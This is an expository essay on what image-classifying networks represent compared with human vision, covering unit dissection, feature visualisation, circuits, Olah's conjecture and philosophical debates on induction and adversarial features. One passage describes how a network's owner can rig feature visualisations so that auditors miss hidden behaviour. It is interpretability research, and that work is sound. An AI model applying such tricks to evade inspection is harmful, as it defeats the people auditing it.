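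The figures for the four classifiers sound worse than they are, because two of the classifiers labelled each image differently and people had to choose between those two labels. The average across the four therefore had to be about 50 per cent. The figures do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, and that people mostly agreed with one another on images where the classifiers confidently disagreed. The classifiers that weren't used to make the images are a fairer guide, and they matched people about two thirds of the time.

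Images that are ambiguous to networks can also divide people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated such images of handwritten digits, for example between 3 and 7, while keeping them close to natural handwriting. They analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people, who could choose any of the ten digits. For nearly 80 per cent of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, though people often strongly preferred one of the two.

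People and networks evidently agree a good deal about which digits look alike, but this agreement concerns visible strokes, not faint patterns. The networks' initial uncertainty also did not predict which images would divide people. For one convolutional network, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.08 before it was trained on people's answers and 0.74 afterward. The low initial correlation is partly to be expected, because the researchers had selected images about which networks were uncertain.

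### The frequency band people use

Researchers can find out which details people use by masking them with noise. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to low-contrast grey photographs, one frequency band at a time. Each band was an octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the photographs into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. For each band, the researchers measured how much noise brought accuracy down to 50 per cent. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, the person or network must depend on that band.

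People relied on a band of frequencies one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a photograph ten degrees wide, that is about 3 to 6 cycles per degree, where human sight is generally most sensitive. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so the highest frequency in each was between 5 and 63 times the lowest. Noise outside the human band therefore impaired the networks but not people. The test measures which frequencies people use rather than which they can perceive, because people can easily see coarse noise outside their band.

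Networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias. Adversarial training made networks more robust but widened their bands, moving them further from the human band. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested that idea. They began with networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. Among these and several control networks, the more robust ones concentrated more of their sensitivity in the human band, with a correlation of 0.98. The researchers then trained other networks to favour the band by scrambling all other frequencies in 30 or 50 per cent of the training images. This did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training networks to favour coarse patterns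 improved robustness a little, but neither kind of training made networks more than slightly more similar to the brain recordings.

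## What the units inside a network represent

Comparing a network's answers with people's shows that the two rely on different evidence, but it does not identify the evidence the network uses. Researchers look for that evidence by examining the units inside the network. If most units respond to things people have words for, such as fur and wheels, the network's evidence may be less different from what people use than adversarial examples suggest.

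In this research, a unit usually means one filter and its responses at every position in the image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any number a network computes from its input, including a weighted mixture of filters or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder.

### Matching units with labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for units that match human concepts. They combined several collections of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then did the following for each unit:

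1. They recorded its response at every position in every image.
2. They found the level that the response exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
3. They enlarged the map of responses to the size of the image and marked the region above that level.
4. They compared this region with the region labelled with each concept.

The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, known as intersection over union:

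$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

*M*ₖ(*x*) is the region marked for unit *k* in image *x*, *L*꜀(*x*) is the region labelled with concept *c*, and the bars mean the number of pixels. If a unit's regions contain 1,000 pixels in total, the regions labelled "dog" contain 1,500 and the two share 300, then the combined area is 2,200 pixels and the score is 300/2,200, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

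The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that even the best examples score only about 0.3. But the scores are hard to judge by their size, because the threshold is fairly strict for common concepts and lenient for rare ones. A unit's region covers 0.5 per cent of positions, so the unit can score at most 0.1 for a concept that fills 5 per cent of them, even if it responds to nothing else. For such a concept, a score of 0.04 means that 42 per cent of the unit's region lies on the concept, compared with 5 per cent by chance. For a concept that fills only 0.5 per cent of positions, an overlap of 8 per cent of the region is enough for the same score.

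It is also unclear how many units should count as matched. Freiesleben points out that only a small fraction of the units in a ResNet passed the threshold. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched 37. In a later version of the method, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 matched 93 different concepts: 51 objects, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit gets only one label, so at least 93 units, or 18 per cent, must have passed.

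People accept descriptions for many more units than that. For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), online workers described in their own words what a unit responded to, and about 60 per cent of units in each layer passed the researchers' test. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, had other workers check these descriptions for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For the units with a valid description, they also compared it with the automatic label. The last two columns give the percentage of votes in favour:

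| Layer | Units with a valid description | Human description | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82 | 37 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76 | 56 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83 | 54 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82 | 59 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91 | 71 |

The workers saw only the 15 image patches that activated a unit most strongly, so a description they accepted may not fit the unit's weaker responses. A quarter of the units in the last layer had no valid description even for their strongest responses.

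#### Whether the units are special

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units seemed as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, there would be little point in studying single units. Bau and colleagues tested the claim by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, chosen so that no information was lost. The next layer can undo the mixing, so the network can be exactly as accurate as before. But the mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer different concepts than the original units did. Units therefore match human concepts much more often than random mixtures do, although the network does not need this to be accurate.

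A label that matches a unit can mislead about what the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and trained it further on scenes. One unit that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls. Of the 117 units whose label changed, 96 had old and new labels that were similar in shape, texture or colour, and only 13 had labels for similar types of object. The "white dog" unit may have been responding to something pale and streaky even before the further training.

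### Removing units

Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must respond when the concept is present, and removing the part must stop the concept from affecting the network's predictions. Overlap scores test only the first condition.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested what happens without certain units. They used the VGG-16 with the 93 matched concepts, which had learned to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They ranked its last 512 convolutional units by how much the loss of each one harmed recognition of ski resorts. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed groups of units by setting their responses to zero. The figures are percentages correct:

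| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the middle column and 0.27 per cent in the last. The pattern was similar for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy for that scene to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

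Freiesleben had found an earlier experiment of this kind unconvincing because removing units reduced accuracy for a class by only about 8 per cent on average. The ski-resort result is much stronger. However, the researchers chose the 20 units by how much damage their removal caused, not by the concept they matched. The experiment therefore shows that recognising a scene depends on a few units, many of which have sensible labels, but not that a network without its snow units can no longer use snow as evidence.

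Networks that generate images provide more direct evidence, because the effect of changing a unit is visible in the picture. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a network that generates pictures of churches, more than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings behind them. Activating door units added doors to walls but not to the sky.

The same study describes adversarial attacks on the scene classifier as attacks on the units that matter most for a class. A unit with a readable label, such as "snow", may therefore respond to a perturbation in which nobody can see snow.

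### Generating an image that excites a unit

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are on its list, so it would miss an unfamiliar feature. Feature visualisation needs no list. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe how it works. The program starts with random noise, computes how a change to each pixel would affect the unit's response, moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. It is the same procedure as an adversarial attack, aimed at a unit inside the network instead of its answer. In general form, the program looks for

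$$x^*=\arg\max_x\big[a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big],$$

where *a*ₖ is the unit's response, *R* is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The generated image can separate the features that excite a unit from those that appear alongside them. For instance, many of the photographs that most excite one unit in GoogLeNet show clocks, but its generated image shows a curve, because the rest of a clock does little to raise the unit's response.

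Without a penalty, the method fails because the image fills with fine, noise-like patterns that strongly activate the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. They don't fully understand the cause, but suspect that both pooling and filters that skip positions create a chequerboard pattern in the gradient.

Researchers have several ways of suppressing the patterns. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image between steps. Both methods also discourage sharp edges, which the unit may respond to. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also restrict the search to images from a generator trained on photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which details come from the unit and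 which from the generator.

#### Pictures adjusted to be readable

All these methods remove the kind of pattern that makes networks seem alien. The research group Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that because researchers keep changes to the method that make the pictures easier to read, readable pictures are no evidence that a network's features are readable. The group compares this practice to a psychologist trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. It accepts such pictures for exploring a network and for showing the most intelligible part of what a unit does.

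The group adds that nobody has shown the suppressed patterns to be absent from real photographs. Some evidence suggests that networks use similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that fragile patterns predict the label in new photographs, and Yin and colleagues' networks classified more than half of ImageNet from fine detail that people can barely see. But the patterns in an unpenalised visualisation may be different. For example, a chequerboard produced by pooling could excite a unit strongly without ever occurring in a photograph.

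Researchers could check whether a unit's picture leaves anything out by removing the fine detail from ordinary photographs and measuring how much the unit's response changes. If the picture shows fur, but the unit's response to furry animals drops sharply without the finest detail, the picture is missing something the network uses.

#### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They took advantage of the fact that generated images look very different from photographs. A small classifier *E*, which gives 0 for a photograph and 1 for a generated image, was right 99.5 per cent of the time. They used it to switch a unit *A* between two behaviours, roughly as follows:

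$$A=\max(0,\,F-kE)+\max\big(0,\,D-k(1-E)\big).$$

*F* is the response of the original unit, *D* is the response of a decoy, neither is negative, and *k* is a very large number. The second term is zero for a photograph, and *A* equals *F*, while the first term is zero during visualisation, and *A* equals *D*. The researchers could choose *D* so that the unit's picture showed the Mona Lisa, and the accuracy of the GoogLeNet they altered fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a different trick, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy. An auditor who relied on such pictures could miss whatever the network's owner wanted to hide.

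Most interpretability research studies networks that nobody has tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. They generated an image for each class, such as "crocodile", and compared the responses it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the responses to photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to those for the generated crocodile than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network can evidently arrive at "crocodile" through different kinds of processing, and the generated image may show a kind that the network does not use for photographs.

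They also found units that did not respond to any image in the ImageNet training set. In three ResNets, these made up between 2.3 and 4.4 per cent of units when each position was counted separately, but less than 1 per cent of whole filters. Visualisations of these units looked like those of other units, so a visualisation can't show whether a network ever uses a unit. GoogLeNet had no such filters, which is somewhat reassuring because much of the most detailed work on units concerns that network.

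### Reading the weights between units

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat features as directions in a layer, usually single units. They study features through visualisation and through the weights, which connect features into what they call circuits. They conjecture that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Most of their examples come from GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1.

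#### Curve detectors

Ten units in one of GoogLeNet's early layers respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each to a different orientation. Images generated to activate these units show curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. Rotating such a photograph weakened one unit's response and strengthened that of the unit for the next orientation. Drawn curves of any colour or brightness also activated the units.

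The weights show how the network builds these units. A unit for larger curves takes input from units for smaller curves in the previous layer, each through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. The large positive weights lie along an arc, so the unit adds up evidence for short pieces of a curve, much as the edge filter in the first section adds up brightness. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this understanding to set the weights of a small network by hand, without any training. Its units responded to drawn curves much as GoogLeNet's did. This is unusually strong evidence that they understood the weights correctly, because a wrong account would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

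There is more doubt about the units' weak responses. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to them. The unit's strong responses were reliably to curves, but they are rare. Over all images, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of its total response. The researchers attribute much of the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked, and they suggest that the unit is better than people at detecting curves. Their evidence is partly circular, because they found the faint curves by visualising the inputs that had excited the unit. Those inputs come largely from earlier line and curve detectors, so the visualisation would tend to look like a curve whether or not the image contained one.

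If they are right, some of what the unit responds to is imperceptible only because it is too faint, and a person would recognise it at higher contrast.

Barely perceptible changes to the orientation or curvature of a drawn curve also shifted these units' responses by several standard deviations. So attackers can exploit a feature even when its meaning is clear to people.

#### High-low frequency detectors

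Curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to detect, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of 15 units in GoogLeNet that its authors had not expected. Each responds to fine detail on one side of a line and only coarse variation on the other, such as the fine feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background.

The weights show that these detectors draw on two groups of earlier units, one that responds to fine textures and one to coarse ones. Each detector adds the fine group and subtracts the coarse group on one side, and does the reverse on the other.

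The family's purpose became clear from the next layer, where eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to it help to detect boundaries, especially between objects. A camera usually focuses on one object and blurs the background, so a sudden change in the amount of detail is a good sign that an object ends there. The detectors in the family also respond to a change from brushed metal to a shiny screen on the same music player, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

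The researchers found similar units in AlexNet and two other networks, always about a third of the way through, so the feature is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. Nobody had thought to look for it, and it depends partly on fine detail, but once somebody had worked it out, a few sentences were enough for people to understand it. Photographers already use the same blur to make a subject stand out.

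These two families are among the best cases, though. They occur in early layers, only a few steps from the pixels, and *Zoom In* mentions thousands of hours spent studying individual units. Olah and colleagues also present a unit that responds to dogs' heads from many angles, but note that some of their tests take much more work for such complex features.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

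Careful study of some units reveals no single meaning. One unit in GoogLeNet responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The images generated for this unit separately show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car bodies, so Olah and colleagues conclude that it isn't responding to something cats and cars have in common, such as a shiny, rounded surface. They call such units polysemantic.

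A single visualisation can easily miss some of a unit's meanings, so *Feature Visualization* recommends generating a group of images at once and rewarding differences between them. This revealed the cats and the cars, but it can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. Freiesleben asks how anyone can know from such conflicting and unnatural pictures that the unit has any meaning at all. Photographs that activate the unit can help answer this, as can removing the unit and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising cats and cars.

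Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to understand. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues suspect that such units result from superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has units. In that case, the network's features may be clear even though its units are not, and researchers should look for them in mixtures of units. For example, the family of curve detectors has gaps at some orientations, and a sparse autoencoder trained on GoogLeNet found a detector that fills one of them.

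### How well people can predict a unit's response

Curve detectors and cat-and-car units are hand-picked examples. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, instead chose 767 units at random from nine networks and tested how well more than 1,900 people understood them. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very little, then had to pick which of two new photographs would activate it more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

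When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks. But the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses, which made the task as easy as possible. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply, and it was close to chance when the examples were generated images. People had learned what a unit responds to most strongly, but not how it behaves on most photographs. The workers who judged descriptions for Network Dissection also saw only the strongest responses, so their high approval rates probably overstate how well the descriptions fit.

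The experiment also included a robust ResNet-50. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues had argued in *Adversarial robustness as a prior for learned representations* (2019) that adversarial training improves feature visualisations. The reasoning is that a robust model has fewer directions in which a tiny, meaningless-looking change strongly excites a unit, so the generated image should contain less noise. Consistent with this, generated images from the robust ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary one, and more than those from every other network except GoogLeNet.

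Even for the robust model, photographs helped more than generated images, and with photographs most differences between networks were not significant. Adversarial training therefore clearly improves the generated images. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that people recognise a robust model's metamers more easily, since researchers make both kinds of image by adjusting pixels until the network responds in a certain way. The results are weaker evidence that a robust model's units respond to clearer things in ordinary photographs.

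### Olah's conjecture

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes Olah's conjecture about how features change as networks improve. Hubinger stresses that the post is an interpretation and may not match Olah's views exactly. According to the conjecture, very simple models, such as a weighted sum of a few quantities, are easy to interpret. Stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use confused approximations instead. With still more capacity, the concepts become clearer. For example, GoogLeNet is easier to interpret than AlexNet. Around human-level performance, models start to become harder to interpret again because their concepts, though still clear, are increasingly alien to people.

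On this view, a feature can look strange either because the network is too weak to have the right concept or because it has a good concept that people lack. Olah thinks that even ordinary image networks have some useful features that people don't anticipate, and has said that he learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from ImageNet models. Most people don't know those cues but could learn them. Olah expects the alien concepts of stronger systems to be similar, very useful to anyone who masters them but increasingly hard to learn.

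#### Counting matched concepts

Network Dissection seems to support the part of the conjecture about weak and moderately strong networks. Zhou and colleagues found the most distinct concepts in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the five. But ResNet's last convolutional layer has about 2,000 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet had many more chances to match a concept. As a share of all units, VGG had the most.

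Other results suggest that the number of units matching a concept can change with little change in accuracy. When the researchers tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and simplified the layers after it, many more concepts matched a unit, although accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Batch normalisation, which rescales the responses in each layer during training, greatly reduced the number of matches but left accuracy almost the same (50.5 per cent, compared with 50.0). Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos in which forcing units to respond to fewer classes made a network less accurate, while discouraging such selectivity could make it more accurate. Even if better networks do have clearer concepts, single units need not represent them.

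#### Comparing networks of different scale

Across the nine networks Zimmermann and colleagues studied, units weren't easier to understand in larger networks or in those trained on more images. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. Units in ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the newest designs, were harder to understand than those in GoogLeNet, the oldest. With generated images, people tended to be less accurate on the more accurate networks. Networks that made more human-like decisions weren't easier to understand either.

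The two networks trained on 400 million captioned images were a partial exception, because their later layers were easier to understand than their earlier ones. This trend was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet. More data may have made the later layers clearer and the early ones less clear.

These results count against a simple version of the conjecture, in which every improvement makes units easier to interpret until a network reaches human level. They don't test the original example, because AlexNet was not among the nine networks. They are also hard to compare with the full conjecture, which predicts that units become easier to interpret and then harder. Image networks already match or exceed people on ImageNet, so a defender could say that the newest ones are past the point where units are easiest to interpret. Participants would do badly with both confused features and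 clear but alien ones, so their scores don't show which kind a unit represents.

Training people could distinguish these cases. If a unit responds to a clear but unfamiliar feature, people should get better at predicting its response with practice, as ophthalmologists got better at telling a person's sex from the retina. If it responds to a mix of unrelated features, practice on some photographs should help much less with new ones. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants never saw the same unit twice within the main task, so their answers can't show whether practice would help.

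#### Looking for features instead of units

Sparse autoencoders might allow a fairer test of Olah's conjecture, because they can find a clear feature that is spread over several units. The 2025 studies by Gorton and Lewis and by Bereska and colleagues did not test the conjecture, because they measured how networks store features, not whether people can understand them. Gorton and Lewis's autoencoders did work better on robust models, which are usually less accurate on ordinary images. A network's responses can therefore become easier to break down into features without the network becoming a better classifier. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to extract features from weak and strong networks in the same way, then ask people to predict when each feature is active.

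## What would make an unfamiliar feature meaningful

People could learn to predict exactly when a feature is active and still not know whether it comes from the cat or the camera. Whether an unfamiliar feature is meaningful depends on which standard we apply:

| Standard | What it requires | Something that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It carries information about the label in new images from the same source | The errors of one network that Nakkiran's perturbations exploit |
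| Stable | It still does so with other cameras, in other places or after small changes | The hummingbird feeder, once the bird is in a forest |
| Caused by the thing depicted | It comes from the animal or patient, not from the equipment or the photographer's habits | The metal token on a chest X-ray |
| Understandable | People can learn to recognise and describe it | Most of what networks use to tell sex from a retina |
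| Usable as a concept | It helps with other tasks and combines with other features | A faint trace of "cat" that helps only networks that learn from labels |

A feature can be stable under small perturbations and still fail in a new setting. A perturbation within the usual budget can't hide a bird feeder, but the feeder doesn't help a network recognise birds in a forest. Stability also depends on how a network learned. Li and colleagues trained networks in four ways on the same images, which had been rebuilt from a robust model, and then attacked them with perturbations of up to 4/255. The networks trained on labels classified 3.5 per cent of the attacked images correctly, and the least robust of the four kinds classified 0.2 per cent correctly.

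Li and colleagues' measure of usability is strict because it scores a feature by its worst result across the training methods tested. Adding another method can lower the score but never raise it. Even a real feature can therefore score low. For example, contrastive learning trains a network to treat differently coloured versions of a picture alike, so it may discard the red of a traffic light. The low score for non-robust features shows that they are specialised, but it doesn't show that they are illusory.

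The table applies the five standards to four patterns:

| | Colour fringes | Sex in retinal images | Texture | Faint patterns in relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Yes, of a patch's position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable | Only with similar lenses | Partly | Partly | Not under attack; unknown for other cameras |
| Caused by the thing depicted | No, by the lens | Probably | Yes | Unknown |
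| Understandable | Yes, once explained | Partly | Yes | Not so far |
| Usable as a concept | Not for recognising objects | Hardly tested | Yes | Only weakly |

Colour fringes are a poor feature here because the researchers wanted a network to learn about objects, but they might be very informative to someone checking whether a photograph had been cropped.

### Which features to project

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which features we may project, or extend from observed cases to new ones. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a version of his puzzle in which "grue" means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds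 after that date.

Grue seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. But people who had grown up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define our words:

| Word | Before 2030 | From 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

So we can't exclude grue just because its definition refers to a time or relies on other colour words. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, also considers the proposal that grue is an unnatural property, but this requires an independent way to tell which properties are natural. We also can't just choose the simpler hypothesis, because which one is simpler depends on the language. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* replies that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should expect clumsy descriptions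 and wrong predictions. That is a good reason to distrust grue, but we need experience to learn which concepts fit the world.

Goodman's own answer was that we project "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that it is established in our practice of classifying things and justifying beliefs. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this does not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) points out that an entrenched habit might be a historical accident.

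The puzzle is why we regard only some of the hypotheses that fit the data as legitimate. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, Goodman asked this while accepting that nobody can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. The paper identifies projectible statements with what scientists call state-of-the-art models. On that view, a feature doesn't have to look natural to be projectible.

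The same problem arises when a network learns from photographs, because many functions fit the training labels equally well but label other images differently. In the pneumonia study, a network could combine signs of disease with signs of which hospital took the X-ray. Like grue, this combination fitted the training cases but did less well elsewhere.

#### Evolution and the sense of similarity

The philosopher W. V. Quine offered a biological reason why green stands out to us and grue doesn't. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes our sense of similarity as an innate animal trait, presumably favored by natural selection because it led to fairly successful expectations. Ancestors who grouped things in misleading ways would have left fewer descendants. This argument relies on evolutionary biology, which rests on induction, so it would not persuade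 anyone who doubts induction altogether.

Quine also thought that science gradually replaces this innate sense with standards of similarity drawn from its theories. Buckner argues from this that if networks have found unfamiliar features that allow better prediction and control, Quine would probably have wanted scientists to use them. The features that attackers exploit are unnatural in Quine's sense, because attackers choose perturbations that change a network's answer but not a person's. But Quine only gave a reason to trust the features that stand out to us, which doesn't imply that we should distrust the rest.

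This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Our ancestors never had to predict how a protein folds or interpret an X-ray, so there is little reason to think evolution prepared us for either. But they did have to recognise animals, which make up a large part of ImageNet. Useful features that people miss are therefore less surprising in medical scans than in pictures of dogs.

### Adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon"

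Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so it does not favor a tail or ears over an equally predictive pattern of pixels. People decide which changes to an image count as small, and then find it strange when a network responds to them. Ilyas and colleagues infer that researchers must build human preferences into training to make models both robust and interpretable. An explanation of a model that relies on non-robust features cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

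The label "cat" refers to a kind of animal, and a dog remains a dog whatever someone does to the pixels of its photograph. A network that labels the altered photograph "cat" is therefore wrong by the standard of its own task, not just from a human point of view, even if it used evidence that is usually reliable. This holds even though ordinary training doesn't favor ears over other predictive features.

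The claim also does not fit every adversarial example. Nakkiran's perturbations cause errors in one network while other networks still give the right answer, so human perception has little to do with those errors. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to attribute adversarial examples to the dataset alone.

#### When all the photographs come from one source

A pattern can predict the labels of new photographs because of how people collected the photographs. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and people used a flash for 80 per cent of the cats and 20 per cent of the dogs. A feature that detects faint traces of the flash will identify the animal correctly 80 per cent of the time. If another feature, which detects part of a whisker, is also right 80 per cent of the time, their accuracy on more pictures from the same collection will not distinguish them. In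 a second collection, where people used a flash equally often for cats and dogs, the flash feature's accuracy drops to 50 per cent, while the whisker feature's can stay at 80.

The relabelling experiment has the same limitation. A perturbation towards "cat" could add traces of a camera flash as easily as traces of a whisker, and a new network that learned either would do well on ordinary test images from the same source. Testing on CIFAR-10.1 helps only a little, because its images come from the same large stock of web pictures as CIFAR-10's. The experiment shows that the faint patterns are predictive, but not whether they come from the animals themselves.

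### Artifacts that still predict

Buckner argues that the debate about adversarial examples has relied on too simple a choice between signal and noise. A pattern can also be an artifact, which arises systematically when an instrument interacts with the world and may predict something very well. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, indicates where a light source is and how strong it is, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light.

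Buckner gives a personal example from a stay in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest set off a visual migraine, with a jagged blind spot spreading across the field of view. The migraine happened nowhere else during that stay, so the blind spot was a perfect sign of cycling through that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

Processing can create predictive artifacts too. Suppose a signal jumps back and forth between −1 and +1, and we approximate it with *n* smooth waves:

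$$S_n(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

With five waves, the approximation overshoots to about 1.18 a twentieth of a cycle after the jump. With 125 waves, it still reaches about 1.18, but only a five-hundredth of a cycle after the jump. This overshoot, the Gibbs phenomenon, also causes the faint ripples that a sharp frequency filter leaves beside edges in photographs. It shows very accurately where the jump is, but makes the wave 18 per cent too high there. Buckner suggests that it could help measure the rhythm of a heartbeat, but could lead to serious mistakes if someone used the height to calibrate a pacemaker.

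A network might similarly pick up real information but distort it in processing. The relabelling experiment does not rule this out, because two networks that process images in similar ways can share an artifact that predicts the label for both.

#### Patterns that people cannot see

An inscrutable pattern is not necessarily an artifact. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three. A patch of plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to another bird and matter a great deal in a mating display. The extra colours are as real as the ones we see. Buckner therefore proposes sorting features in three steps:

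1. Test on new data whether a feature is predictive.
2. Find out whether people can understand it.
3. If they can't, find out whether it is an artifact or a real pattern that only non-human processing can detect.

Buckner would treat artifacts with suspicion until someone explains where they come from. Scientists can then remove them or use them, as weather forecasters use the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when its source moves.

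In the second step, Buckner equates understandable features with robust ones, but attackers can exploit a curve detector even though people understand curves. The third step omits the fragments of visible features that Springer and colleagues describe. A piece of a dog's nose may be incomprehensible by itself without being an artifact or requiring alien perception.

The word "artifact" is also ambiguous. If it means an unwanted pattern, then whether a pattern counts as an artifact depends on someone's purpose. Buckner says the lens flares in a *Star Trek* film were not artifacts, because the director, J. J. Abrams, wanted them there. It seems clearer to define an artifact by its origin alone and to ask separately whether anyone wants it.

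#### Many weak cues together

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes two ways a feature can be both useful and fragile. In one, which Buckner calls a "containment", the feature mixes a good cue with a useless, fragile one. Goh raised this case as an objection to the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues. Buckner compares the mixture to grue and would discard it, because the good cue alone predicts at least as well. Unlike grue, the mixture can be detected in data we already have.

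The other, an "ensemble", combines many weak cues. Suppose each of 10,000 independent cues averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Each cue alone is right 50.8 per cent of the time, but their sum is right 97.7 per cent of the time. If an attacker shifts every cue by 0.04 in the wrong direction, the sum is right only 2.3 per cent of the time. Buckner thinks science might want to keep such combinations, and that we might call one a texture if we could recognise it. A person who examined the cues one at a time would find almost nothing, even though together they distinguish cats from dogs.

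#### Ways to tell an artifact from a real pattern

One of Buckner's proposals is triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully trustworthy. If several very different methods find the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. Li and colleagues did something similar when they compared four ways of training. But networks trained on the same photographs are all exposed to the same traces left by the cameras, so researchers need to vary the cameras as well as the networks.

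Buckner also suggests intervening on the feature. If scientists could make a protein fold differently by altering a pattern that a network had found in proteins, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. Taking medicine for the migraine, by contrast, would change nothing about the forest.

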